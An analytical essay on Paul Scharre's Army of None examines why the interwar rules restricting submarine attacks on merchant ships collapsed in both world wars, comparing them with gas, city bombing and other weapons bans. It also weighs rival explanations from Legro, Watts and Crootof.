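# Paul Scharre's Army of None and the lesson of submarine warfare rules for weapons bans

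## The rules on submarine warfare and how they collapsed, 1899–1945

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst and former Army Ranger who, as a Pentagon official, led the group that drafted the US military's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. His book *Army of None* (2018) asks how far armed forces should let machines decide to kill, and whether states could agree on a limit. He defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, searches for, selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack. The rules on submarines are one of the book's main examples of a failed attempt to restrict a weapon. Scharre blames the failure on the rules allowing submarines to be used in some circumstances but not others. Governments negotiated over those rules for almost forty years, and in both world wars submarines ended up sinking merchant ships on sight.

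### The prize rules

Navies at war attack enemy trade as well as enemy warships, and the law treated the two targets very differently. A warship could attack another warship without warning. A merchant ship, even an enemy one, counted as a civilian object with a civilian crew, and a warship was supposed to capture her. The prize rules (a captured ship was a "prize") set out how. The warship signalled the merchant ship to stop, firing a blank charge and then a shot across her bow if she ignored the signal. A boarding party then read her papers and searched her cargo. The captor could take an enemy ship whatever she carried, and a neutral one if she was running a blockade, working for the enemy or carrying contraband (goods useful to the enemy's war effort). A prize crew then sailed her to port, where a court ruled on the capture. Sinking her at sea was a last resort, and the captor first had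 to move the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers to a place of safety, as the retired American admiral and law professor Robertson explains in *U.S. Policy on Targeting Enemy Merchant Shipping*. A ship lost this protection only if she fought back or persistently refused to stop.

A cruiser could do all of this, but a submarine had trouble at nearly every step. It was slow, and a merchant ship that spotted it on the horizon could usually get away, so it had to approach underwater. According to a 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, it then had a few minutes to surface close by and make a summons that the other crew could recognise. Surfacing gave up its one advantage, concealment, and left it vulnerable. A single shell could sink it, and so could a freighter that rammed it. Even if the ship stopped and the search turned up contraband, the submarine had no men to spare for a prize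 crew and no room for captives, so it could neither bring the ship in nor lawfully sink her.

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, Russia proposed that states give up submarines, but the delegates voted the idea down. Most of them thought of the submarine as a short-range craft for guarding coasts, of interest mainly to countries that could not afford a large fleet. When governments met again at The Hague in 1907, a Belgian delegate recalled the Russian proposal with some regret, but nobody took it up. The conventions of that year left the prize rules as they were, and neither they nor the London Declaration of 1909 mentioned submarines. The declaration let a warship destroy a captured neutral ship if taking it into port would endanger the warship or its operations, but no state ratified it.

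### The First World War

For the first few months of the war, German submarines mostly kept to the rules. In October 1914 the U-17 stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off the coast of Norway, sent men aboard to examine her papers, let her crew get into the lifeboats and sank her. German naval officers saw the potential of such attacks and began pressing for a campaign against British trade. The Chancellor resisted for a while because he worried about how neutral countries would react.

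On 2 November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, which amounted to a blockade of Germany. Germany responded on 4 February 1915 by declaring a "war zone" around the British Isles, where its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning. Each government called its measure a reprisal for the other's illegal acts.

Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, assured Parliament that the guns were purely defensive and that the ships would not fight warships. The British ambassador told the United States that the ships would never fire unless fired upon. But in confidential orders, the Admiralty told ships' masters to open fire if they thought a submarine was pursuing them with hostile intent, even if it had done nothing hostile yet, and allowed them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile.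 In other instructions, it told them to ram. A U-boat commander who surfaced to give the warning required by law therefore risked attack from the ship he was trying to warn. Britain nevertheless continued to claim civilian status for these ships.

Early in 1915, the United States tried to broker a compromise under which neither side would use submarines against merchant ships except to stop and search them. Germany accepted conditionally. Britain refused, arguing that Germany's war zone already amounted to claiming the right to torpedo ships on sight and that submarines could not follow the stop-and-search procedure. The second reason was true, and it is hard to see how the American plan would have solved that problem.

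On 7 May 1915 the U-20 torpedoed the liner *Lusitania* without warning and killed more than a thousand people, 128 of them Americans. In its protest, the United States accepted that submarines could not attack commerce without breaking the rules, and argued that they should therefore not attack it at all. After another sinking that summer, Germany ordered its commanders not to sink passenger ships without warning. Attacks on merchant ships fell for the rest of 1915 and were intermittent through 1916. In January 1916 the United States also objected to the British practice of arming merchant ships. It wrote to all the belligerents that a gun on a merchant ship now looked like an offensive weapon, since its only plausible use was to prevent a submarine from making a search, but neither side gave way.

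A year later Germany, trying to break the stalemate on land, announced unrestricted submarine warfare, in which its U-boats would sink merchant ships without warning and without providing for the people aboard. The United States broke off relations within days and declared war in April 1917. That month German submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping, the highest monthly total of either world war. Over the whole war they sank around 5,000 merchant ships, totaling about 12 million tons.

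### From Washington to London, 1921–1936

Britain had nearly lost the First World War to submarines, and at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 it proposed abolishing them. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* follows the debate day by day. Lord Lee, the head of the Admiralty, called submarine warfare murder and piracy. He offered to scrap Britain's entire submarine fleet, which at 80,000 tons was the largest in the world, if the other powers would do the same, but none agreed. The French delegate, Albert Sarraut, said the war was a reason to condemn the belligerent, not the submarine, which was an excellent defence for a country with few battleships. Japan liked submarines because they were cheap. Italy wanted them to guard its sea routes, and doubted that five navies could settle the matter for everyone else. The United States had favoured abolition three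 years earlier, but it was now concerned with defending the Philippines and its other Pacific islands, probably against Japan.

Britain was self-interested too. An American submarine officer, Captain Bemis, remarked before the conference that Britain would naturally welcome a ban on a weapon that challenged its command of the sea.

After the proposal to abolish submarines failed, the conference turned to rules for their use. The draft treaty of 1922 restated the prize rules, applied them to submarines without exception, and added that a submarine unable to follow them must let the ship go. Anyone who broke them, even under orders, would face trial "as if for an act of piracy". Article 4 went further. The signatories recognised that submarines could not in practice be used against commerce without breaking the law, as had happened in the First World War, and so prohibited that use. This would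 have let navies keep submarines for fighting warships but barred them from attacking merchant ships, instead of holding them to a procedure made for cruisers. France did not ratify the treaty, so it never came into force, and Article 4 was never tested in war.

The drafters also did not define "merchant ship". Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, report that the Italian delegate asked for a definition. Elihu Root, the former US Secretary of State who had proposed the rules, replied that no term in international law was better understood and that defining it would only confuse matters. His reply was strange, because freighters had just spent four years of war carrying guns and under orders to ram submarines.

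The same five powers tried again in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, this time without the ban on commerce raiding. Article 22 required submarines to obey the same rules as surface ships. Unless a merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted search, neither a submarine nor a surface warship could sink or disable it without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless land was near, or another ship stood by to pick people up, and the sea and weather allowed it. The rest of the treaty expired in 1936, but the powers preserved this article word for word in that year's London Protocol. Germany was the first country to accept the invitation to join, according to *Submarine and Place of Safety*, a 1941 law journal comment. Robertson notes that by the outbreak of war in 1939, every future belligerent except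 Romania had joined.

The text did not define "merchant vessel." The jurists who drafted the 1930 article recorded that the term excluded a ship taking part in hostilities in such a way as to lose her immunity, but they did not list which acts would count.

### The Second World War

The German navy had copied the Protocol into its prize code, and on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered all German ships to observe the rules. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, explains that Hitler did so because he hoped to avoid a serious fight with Britain and the United States and remembered how the U-boats had damaged Germany's position in 1917.

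The first breach came that same evening, when the U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* about 250 miles northwest of Ireland, killing 112 people. Its commander, Fritz-Julius Lemp, claimed that the ship was zigzagging without lights and that he had taken her for an armed auxiliary cruiser. Legro finds that she was doing neither and that the evening was clear, though he thinks it unlikely that Lemp sank a passenger liner on purpose. The British government called the sinking deliberate and introduced defensive measures, which German submariners then cited to their superiors as grounds for dropping the restrictions.

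Germany could cite British measures to justify attacking merchant ships without warning. Britain had again armed its merchant ships, and a handbook issued to their masters in 1938 allowed them to fire first once the enemy had begun sinking ships without warning. On 1 October 1939 the Admiralty announced that it had told masters to ram U-boats where they could. Radio added to the danger for submarines, because even an unarmed merchant ship could now report a submarine's position and bring aircraft within minutes. Germany loosened its orders step by step, first for ships that used their radios after being told to stop and for ships sailing without lights near Britain. On 17 October, just over six weeks into the war, it ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships. Britain followed in the spring of 1940, ordering its submarines in the waters between Denmark and Norway to attack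 every German ship by day and every ship of any kind by night.

The United States went straight to unrestricted submarine warfare, without intermediate stages. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy told its Pacific commander to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". At Washington in 1921, the American delegation had read out an advisers' report predicting that the public would bring down any administration that tried this, but no administration fell. The military lawyer Fenrick writes in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper* that American submarines had put to sea with a booklet of instructions requiring them to follow the London Protocol. He also cites a study by the historian Talbott, who argues that the Navy had decided to discard those rules some time before the attack.

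Axis submarines sank roughly 2,800 Allied and neutral merchant ships during World War II, totaling more than 14 million tons. American submarines sank about 1,100 Japanese merchant ships, totaling nearly 5 million tons, and did much to cut Japan off from its oil and raw materials.

### The Dönitz judgment and the status of the 1936 rules

After the war the Allies tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, commander of the U-boats and later of the whole German navy, at Nuremberg. The charges included waging unrestricted submarine warfare in violation of the 1936 Protocol. His lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, focused on the undefined term. He said everyone agreed that a submarine could sink a ship in convoy without warning, because accepting an escort counted as resistance. He then asked the judges to imagine a fast liner escorted by a slow trawler with two guns. If the trawler were removed and its guns mounted on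 the liner, he argued, the prosecution's theory would make the liner a protected civilian ship, entitled to a warning and, in practice, able to fire first.

The tribunal accepted this for British armed merchant ships and declined to convict him for attacking them. It did not accept the German zones in which U-boats sank neutral ships on sight. The judges reasoned that such zones had been notorious since 1915, yet the states that wrote the Protocol had made no exception for them. Mallison and Mallison think this was unworkable, since neutral and British ships often sailed in the same convoys and Britain closed its ports to neutrals that refused its terms. Their objection is fair for neutrals in convoy, but it is a much weaker defence of the order itself, which covered any neutral ship found in the zone.

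The judges also held that Dönitz had broken the Protocol by forbidding rescue, an order that CIMSEC's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* dates to early 1940. He gave a later and more famous order after the U-156 sank the troopship *Laconia* in September 1942. The U-boat's crew found that the ship was carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners and radioed in plain language for help, promising not to attack any ship that came. Dönitz sent other U-boats to join the rescue. On the fourth day an American bomber attacked the U-156 while it was towing lifeboats and displaying a red cross. Dönitz then told all his commanders to rescue nobody. The tribunal censured the wording of that order but did not convict him on it.

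The judges sentenced Dönitz to ten years in prison but said they had based no part of the sentence on his breaches of submarine law. They cited the British order of 1940 and a written statement from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

Lawyers have disagreed ever since about how much of the law survived. In 1955 the American naval officer Alex Kerr declared the Protocol obsolete and defunct. Robertson answered a year later that a court cannot find a man guilty under a defunct rule, and that withholding punishment was only mitigation. Robertson seems right on the narrow question of whether the Protocol is still law. No party has renounced it, and lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, lists 53 parties and gives it as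 in force. Even during the wars, governments that pleaded reprisal or said that enemy freighters had become warships were admitting that a rule existed.

It is unclear how much the rule still forbids. The US Navy's 1987 handbook excused submarines from providing for the safety of those aboard an enemy merchant ship if the ship was armed, in convoy or passing on intelligence. It also excused them if the enemy had drawn its merchant fleet into the war effort and compliance would endanger the submarine or prevent it from carrying out its mission. In a war like the Second World War, these exceptions would cover nearly every merchant ship a submarine would want to sink. Fenrick thinks the Protocol still protects real merchant ships, which are likely to be found in smaller wars such as Korea or the Falklands, where much of the trade at sea has nothing to do with the fighting.

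## What Army of None says makes weapons bans hold or fail

Chapter 20 of *Army of None* has a table of 43 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Two of the rows cover submarines. Scharre marks most of the attempts as successes, failures or something in between, and tries to work out from the record why some held.

### Three factors and three conditions

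In Scharre's view, a ban's success seems to depend on three factors: the weapon's perceived horribleness, its perceived military utility and the number of states that have to cooperate. Horribleness covers the suffering a weapon causes soldiers, its harm to civilians and its danger to stability between states. Military utility means how much governments believe the weapon helps them win. Nuclear weapons are worse than chemical weapons by any measure, but they can decide a war, and the states that have them have kept them. Chemical weapons are useful but far from decisive. Scharre points out that if Saddam Hussein had used them against American troops in 1991 or 2003, more Americans might have died, but the course of the wars would not have changed.

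The number of states matters because a single defector can unravel an agreement. Scharre thinks arms control was easier during the Cold War, when there were two great powers, than in the early twentieth century, when all the powers had to agree.

Scharre gives treaties little credit for stopping governments from breaking their word in the middle of a war. States have broken binding treaties and kept to unwritten limits, and a country that wins the war faces no legal penalty. He thinks the real restraint is reciprocity, the fear that the enemy will respond in kind. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany used it to murder people in the Holocaust, but neither used it against an enemy that could retaliate with gas.

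Reciprocity works only if both sides have the same limit in mind. Scharre borrows the idea of a focal point from Thomas Schelling, the American economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Enemies at war can rarely negotiate, so each has to guess which limit the other would observe, and they are most likely to guess the same one if it is simple enough to stand out. Schelling's example was poison gas. He could imagine many partial limits, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only in defence, or no gas without warning, but each would raise questions about how much, where and under what circumstances that "no gas" avoids. The prize rules, with their conditions and exceptions, look a lot like Schelling's partial limits.

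Scharre also says that states need transparency, meaning that each must have some way of knowing whether the others are complying. This doesn't always require formal inspections. The 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas had none, and some weapons, such as warships, are too big to hide.

In chapter 21, on autonomous weapons, Scharre gives a different list. He writes that any attempt at restraint must meet three conditions: a clear focal point, horribleness that outweighs military utility, and transparency. This list combines horribleness and utility, which were separate factors in chapter 20, and makes requirements of the focal point and transparency, which were only supporting remarks there. Scharre drops the number of states without explanation. Reciprocity is also missing, although he repeats just before the list that fear of it is what generates restraint.

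Reciprocity connects the two lists. A government weighs a weapon's horribleness against its utility to decide whether it wants restraint. If it does, reciprocity keeps it compliant, and most of the other items are conditions for reciprocity to work. Both sides have to know what is banned and be able to detect violations, and the more states there are, the more likely it is that one will break the ban. Scharre doesn't present the argument in this order, but it accounts for everything on both lists.

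### What Scharre says about submarines

Scharre says very little about the submarine rules in these chapters. He includes them in several lists of failures, usually next to the rules on bombing and incendiary weapons, and explains their failure in one sentence. He writes that attempts to restrict warfare from undersea or the air failed "most likely because the regulations were ...". He adds that "no submarines" or "no aircraft" would have been clearer. In chapter 21 he remarks that a code of conduct for military robots would probably collapse in war, as the submarine rules did.

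In one row of the table, Scharre records the attempted bans of 1899 and 1921–22 as "never ratified". In another, he records that "compliance collapsed in war" for the use restrictions of 1907, 1930 and 1936. Neither row is quite right. The 1907 conventions never mentioned submarines, and states never had a complete ban on submarines to ratify, since the treaty that France failed to ratify only restricted their use. Scharre suggests that a complete ban would have been clearer, but governments rejected one twice and never tried it.

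### Poison gas and city bombing

Scharre's best evidence for simple rules comes from comparing chemical weapons with the bombing of cities. All the major powers had chemical weapons in the Second World War but did not use them on each other, even as the war devastated Europe. Britain and Germany also tried to avoid bombing each other's cities, but that restraint lasted less than a year.

The book gives the bombing story one paragraph, and *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) covers it at greater length. (Megan Lamberth was Scharre's colleague at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.) When war broke out, President Roosevelt asked the European governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the 1907 Hague rules protected only undefended cities and Warsaw had defences.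 Poland could do little in return. Hitler was much more careful with Britain, and initially forbade air attacks even on British naval forces unless the British attacked first.

German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then began bombing oil, rail and industrial targets in Germany, but its aim was so poor that it was effectively bombing the surrounding towns. Germany responded with small raids on British industry and airfields, and Hitler reserved for himself the decision to order "terror attacks" in reprisal. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers got lost in the dark and hit central London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin, Hitler announced that he would eradicate British cities, and the Blitz followed.

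Scharre argues that restraint on bombing cities failed while restraint on gas held because bombing could escalate in small steps, whereas any use of gas would have been an unmistakable decision to escalate. Bombers were already in use, first against ships and then against military targets on land, and each step towards the cities was small enough that a crew could even take it by accident. He rejects the explanation that bombing was more effective or less horrible than gas.

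This is a good argument, but the comparison is less exact than it seems, because Scharre's factor is *perceived* utility, and before the war people expected a great deal from bombing. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed that its effect on morale was twenty times its material effect, and Britain built its long-range bomber force on the theory that attacks on cities could break a country's will to fight. Scharre and Lamberth reply that no evidence shows that political leaders expected a quick surrender. They also say that both sides came to hope that bombing would wear the other down. Few people had such hopes for gas by then.

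Scharre and Lamberth use military usefulness to explain why gas was used in one world war and not the next. In 1915 nobody knew how well it would work, and both sides were desperate to break the stalemate. By 1939 everyone knew that it would bring retaliation and little else. They call the 1925 protocol a helpful focal point but say it wasn't decisive. The simplicity of "no gas" may well have helped the powers maintain a restraint they already wanted, but the case doesn't show that a simple rule can stop one side from using a weapon it thinks it needs.

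### Four weapons, factor by factor

Blinding lasers are a useful fourth case because the ban came before anyone had fielded the weapon. In 1995 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, prohibited lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. Scharre doesn't score these cases one by one, so some of the entries below, especially those on reciprocity and transparency, are inferences from the history.

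| | Submarines against merchant ships | Poison gas, 1939–45 | City bombing, 1939–40 | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived horribleness | High | High | High | High |
| Perceived military utility | Very high | Low | Disputed; air forces expected much | Modest; dazzlers do a similar job |
| States needed | All the naval powers | All the major powers | Mainly Britain and Germany | Many, since many could build one |
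| Reciprocity | Weak for Germany, which had less sea trade to lose | Strong | Strong, until reprisals drove escalation | Plausible but untested |
| Focal point | None in the rules adopted | "No gas" | None | No lasers designed to blind |
| Transparency | Sinkings visible, circumstances disputed | Use easy to see | Raids visible, intentions unclear | No inspections |
| Outcome | Collapsed in both wars | Held between the great powers | Collapsed | Held |

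People thought all four weapons were horrible, so that doesn't explain why some bans held and others failed. The number of states that had to cooperate doesn't explain it either. Restricting gas required cooperation among roughly the same powers as restricting submarines, and restricting city bombing required it mainly between two. Transparency explains little, since nobody could hide a sunken liner or a burning city, although governments argued at length about who had started the attacks.

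That leaves utility, reciprocity and the focal point. Submarines do badly on all three, so the case can't show which one made the rules fail. Scharre's explanation fits Germany in the autumn of 1939, when it loosened its orders one category of ship at a time. It fits Germany in 1917 and the United States in 1941 much less well. Both governments knowingly adopted unrestricted submarine warfare by explicit order, and it is hard to see how a clearer line would have stopped them.

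### Complete bans and their definitions

Scharre concludes from cases like these that complete bans generally do better than restrictions on use. He counts the bans on expanding bullets, biological weapons and blinding lasers among the successes. His table labels only three cases "regulated use": submarines and the 1980 CCW protocols on land mines and incendiary weapons. None of the three is a clear success. He treats city bombing the same way in the text, which makes it a fourth case.

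But governments choose which kind of rule to write. They tend to accept a complete ban on a weapon they can do without, and to accept only limits on how they use one they value. Scharre himself observes that many ineffective weapons have been banned. If the complicated rules cover useful weapons, they will have a bad record even if their complexity does no harm.

Land mines partly answer this objection, because states tried both approaches on the same weapon. The 1980 protocol told armies to keep mines away from civilians or mark the minefields, and many ignored it. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibited antipersonnel mines altogether, and Scharre and Lamberth report that states have since removed or destroyed more than 53 million. But the United States, Russia and China did not join, and the states that did were already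 more willing to give up their mines, so the treaty's results may not be due to the complete ban alone.

The 1997 treaty is also less simple than it sounds. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines, but the treaty's definition excludes mines meant for vehicles, even if they have anti-handling devices that can kill a person. Members of the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions make the same promise about bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives. That treaty's definition excludes a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Australia made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. Scharre thinks putting the exceptions in the definition is clever, because a weapon is easier to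 stigmatise if it seems illegitimate in all circumstances.

The London Protocol of 1936 also hid exceptions in a definition, with disastrous results: a ship that took part in hostilities was no longer a "merchant vessel". An official can check a shell against the cluster munition treaty in peacetime by counting and weighing what is inside. But a submarine captain had to judge through a periscope whether a freighter still counted as a merchant vessel, which depended on what her crew was doing that day. Where the drafters put the exceptions seems to matter less than whether anyone can apply them under fire. Scharre and Lamberth make a similar point when they say that complicated rules may last better in peacetime. The American and Soviet missile treaties were full of technical detail, but they involved only two parties and limited what each could build or deploy, not how it fought.

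### The 2022 revision

In their 2022 paper, Scharre and Lamberth sort the factors into two groups. Desirability is the familiar weighing of military value against horribleness. Feasibility is whether a restraint that states want can last, which depends on a clear line, the number of states, their ability to verify each other's behaviour and their capacity to comply. Capacity to comply, which was on neither of the 2018 lists, means that forces must be able to obey the rule in practice without losing the value of the weapon or endangering themselves.

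Scharre and Lamberth apply this to submarines, and write that the "essential problem" was the submarines' ability to comply with the law on merchant ships. The First World War had made that problem obvious, so they call the later treaties that repeated the old duties "effectively pointless".

Capacity to comply also helps explain why restraint held for gas but not for bombing. Governments could keep gas in storage under central control, but they had to leave bombers and submarines in the hands of junior officers, who made mistakes. The stray raid on London was one such mistake, and a similar one came on the first evening of the war, when U-30 sank the *Athenia* against Hitler's orders.

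Scharre and Lamberth present all this as a refinement. They still call clarity essential and say that the submarine rules failed where complete bans succeeded. For submarines, though, it is a new explanation. The core of the 1930 rule, to get the people to safety before sinking the ship, was fairly simple. U-boat captains understood it, but obeying it could get them killed. A rule requiring a warning to every merchant ship, even one that resisted, would have been simpler and even harder to obey. The 2018 explanation still works for the undefined term "merchant vessel", and the two problems reinforced each other, because a gun on a freighter made it both harder to classify and more dangerous to approach.

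The new factor is hard to separate from military utility. A submarine could always comply by letting the ship go, as the 1922 treaty required if the submarine could not follow the procedure. But Germany would then have had to give up most of its campaign against British trade. So when Scharre and Lamberth say that submarines could not comply, they partly mean that governments would not accept the military disadvantage of complying.

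Under the conditions *Army of None* gives for a successful ban, either of two changes might have helped the submarine rules. One is a different balance between submarines and merchant ships. If freighters had been unable to hurt a surfaced submarine, more captains could have behaved as the U-17's did with the *Glitra*, although in the mid-Atlantic they would still have had nowhere to put the crew. The other is a complete ban, which would have removed both the vague definition and the unworkable procedure. But under the same conditions states must first find a ban desirable, and most of the naval powers did not.

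Scharre and Lamberth also mention that states could have agreed to use submarines only against warships, but they think nothing short of a complete ban offered a focal point as clear as "no gas". They don't discuss Article 4 of the 1922 treaty, which would have imposed almost exactly that limit. "No submarine attacks on merchant ships" is nearly as simple as "no gas", and a captain could have obeyed it without surfacing. The rule would still have deprived Germany of its best weapon against Britain, and it would have left unclear when an armed freighter stops being a merchant ship.

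## Other explanations of why the submarine rules failed

Scharre compares submarines with gas and city bombing to show that simple rules last longer than complicated ones. More than twenty years earlier, the American political scientist Legro compared the same three weapons and concluded instead that restraint depended mostly on what each country's armed services believed about the right way to fight.

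### Organisational culture

Legro argues that in 1939 governments wanted limits on all three weapons, even though they considered them militarily significant. Accidents then strained the limits, and Legro asks why only some accidents led to escalation.

He thinks the existing theories predict the events of the war poorly. The Prussian general Clausewitz's idea of "friction", the confusion and bad luck that upset every plan in war, explains why accidents happen but not which ones will matter. Another theory is the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures make the other feel less safe, until both are quick to shoot. This fits encounters between U-boats and armed freighters fairly well. A third theory holds that all military organisations want independence and prefer to attack, so they all push for escalation once a war has begun, but not all armies pushed to use gas.

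Legro instead blames organisational culture, his term for a military service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. If a weapon suits those beliefs, the service will treat an accident as a provocation, use it as propaganda and tell its government how much it could gain by escalating. Otherwise, it will accept that the incident was an accident, keep quiet about it and try to reassure the enemy.

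This also explains why Britain and Germany often wanted different things, which Scharre's account leaves out. The German navy saw the submarine as a weapon against trade, but the Royal Navy favoured battleships and thought of submarines mainly as a way to fight other warships. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, while the Luftwaffe put more of its effort into supporting the army. So Germany was keener to escalate submarine warfare, and Britain was keener to escalate bombing.

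### How strong the rules were

In a 1997 article, *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro compared this explanation with the idea that an international rule's strength determines whether it restrains states. He measured strength by a rule's specificity (how clearly it sets out what states may and may not do), durability (how long it has existed and how well it has survived violations), and concordance (how widely states accept it).

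On these measures the submarine rules were the strongest of the three, yet they were the first to be broken. They rested on the prize rules, which were much older than the submarine, and governments had restated them after the violations of the First World War. By 1939 almost every country that would fight in the war had accepted them. The 1925 ban on gas held, although it had weaker support. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, and the United States and Japan hadn't ratified it. The rules on bombing were weaker still, since governments never adopted the detailed code that a commission of jurists drafted in 1923.

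Legro then looked at eight cases, each pairing one country with one weapon. The strength of the rule fitted the outcome in 3.5 cases, and organisational culture fitted it in seven. The exception was the US Navy. Its culture centred on battleships, like the Royal Navy's, so it should have preferred restraint. But it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of Pearl Harbor.

These results don't quite test Scharre's claim that *clear* rules last, because clarity is only one of Legro's three measures. Legro calls it specificity, and rated it very high for gas, medium for submarines and low for bombing. The clarity column below scores the eight cases again using those ratings alone. A high rating predicts that a government will want restraint, and a low rating predicts that it will want to escalate. A medium rating predicts something in between and gets half a point either way. The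 column is a new calculation that follows Legro's method but does not appear in his work.

| Case | What the government preferred | Overall rule strength | Clarity alone | Organisational culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, Britain | Restraint | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Submarines, Germany | Escalation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Submarines, United States | Escalation | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bombing, Britain | Escalation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
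| Bombing, Germany | Restraint | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gas, three countries | Restraint | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 8 | | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

A rule's clarity predicts restraint much better than its overall strength does, which supports Scharre's argument. Most of the improvement comes from gas, where the clearest rule coincided with restraint in all three countries. The submarine cases support clarity less than they seem to, because a medium rating scores 1.5 points there whatever the three governments wanted.

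Clarity also can't explain why Britain and Germany differed, because they were under the same rules. Neither can any other explanation that gives each weapon a single rating for all countries. Such an explanation could score at most six on these eight cases, and clarity is already close to that. Culture can score higher because it varies from country to country.

But Legro scores what governments preferred, which often differed from what they did. He counts Britain as preferring restraint in submarine warfare, although in the spring of 1940 it ordered its submarines to sink ships on sight. He counts Germany as preferring restraint in bombing, although it went on to bomb London for months. Scoring preferences is reasonable because, once the enemy has broken a rule, a government's response is little evidence of whether it would have broken the rule first.

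Scharre, however, asks whether restraint lasts between enemies, and the acts matter more for that question. All three countries eventually used submarines without restriction, both air forces bombed cities, and none of the governments in the gas cases used gas against an enemy that could retaliate with it. Rescoring the eight cases on those acts (also a new calculation) gives clarity 6.5 and culture only 5, while overall rule strength stays at 3.5.

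That looks like a win for Scharre, but I would not put much weight on it.

The cases aren't independent, since one side's escalation usually led to the other's. Culture and clarity may also explain different things. Culture better explains who wanted to break a rule, and clarity may help explain why the rule didn't survive once somebody did.

### Military utility

A simpler explanation is that submarines were too useful to give up. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, lists six characteristics that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon:

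- how effective it is
- how new it is
- how widely armed forces have deployed it
- whether military doctors can treat the wounds it causes
- how far it upsets the existing balance of power
- how notorious it is with the public

He argues that a weapon can be effective by winning wars or by reaching enemy forces and weak points that were previously out of reach. Submarines were extremely effective in the second way, because they could attack shipping that a stronger surface fleet was protecting. By the Second World War they were also widely deployed, and they threatened British naval supremacy. Only the submarine's notoriety clearly favoured restraint. Limits on submarines failed even though the American delegation at Washington in 1921–22 received 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for them and only 4,000 in favour of the free use of submarines.

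Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, lists eight factors that affect whether a weapons ban succeeds. The list covers only bans, and Scharre and Lamberth summarise it. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and less likely if the weapon has proved its military value or does something no other weapon can. A clear and narrow ban helps, and so may an earlier treaty or public pressure. The last two factors are how many states join and which ones. Crootof agrees with Scharre that clarity matters, but she and Watts both consider the weapon's effectiveness the most important factor.

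On submarines, Watts draws on the American military lawyer W. Hays Parks, who thought the rules may have been doomed from the start because submarines were so effective. Parks also thought the rules were disingenuous, because Britain and its supporters had failed to get rid of submarines through arms control and were trying to make them useless through humanitarian law. If he is right, the procedure was partly meant to be impossible to follow, and clearer drafting would not have helped. Lin (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes the general argument that states ignored the humanitarian purpose of the rules once obeying them made their forces less effective.

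Legro's theory gets the American case wrong, but utility explains it well. Japan was an island that depended on imported oil and raw materials, so the US Navy had an obvious reason to attack its shipping, whatever American officers thought about battleships. Utility can also explain why Britain and Germany wanted different things at sea. Britain depended on seaborne imports, which made submarines a promising weapon for Germany. Germany had much less trade at sea, and the Royal Navy could stop most of it with surface ships.

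Legro rejected military effectiveness as an explanation. If governments thought submarines, bombers and poison gas were all significant, usefulness alone can't explain why they used the first two and left gas in storage. He also thinks that a service's culture shapes its view of what is useful, and he argued in his earlier article that a service that likes a weapon will stress the advantages of escalating with it. The early months of the war give him some support. Germany began with 57 submarines, far too few to cut Britain off, and fewer than half of them were suited to the Atlantic. Britain began bombing German industry at night with aircraft that often couldn't find the right town.

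How well utility explains Legro's cases depends largely on how useful gas was. If gas was nearly useless and the other two weapons were valuable, utility fits six of the eight cases, the most possible when each weapon gets a single rating. If gas was as valuable as the others, utility fits only three. Scharre and Lamberth place gas somewhere in between. They point out that even the threat of gas forces soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. They think this advantage was real but was outweighed by the suffering gas caused and the fear of retaliation.

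That seems about right, and it helps explain the submarine case. Gas would have given either side a modest advantage until the other side retaliated. Submarines offered Germany a chance of defeating Britain, and Germany had less shipping of its own to lose. Culture probably affected how soon the German navy asked to be freed from the rules and how hard it pressed. But a government that believed submarines could decide the war would have been under great pressure to use them even if its admirals had preferred battleships.

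Scharre's theory allows for these explanations, since he also weighs a weapon's utility against its horribleness. They conflict only with his one sentence saying that the submarine rules most likely failed because they were too nuanced. His theory would equally support saying that they failed because submarines were too useful.

### Would a complete ban have worked?

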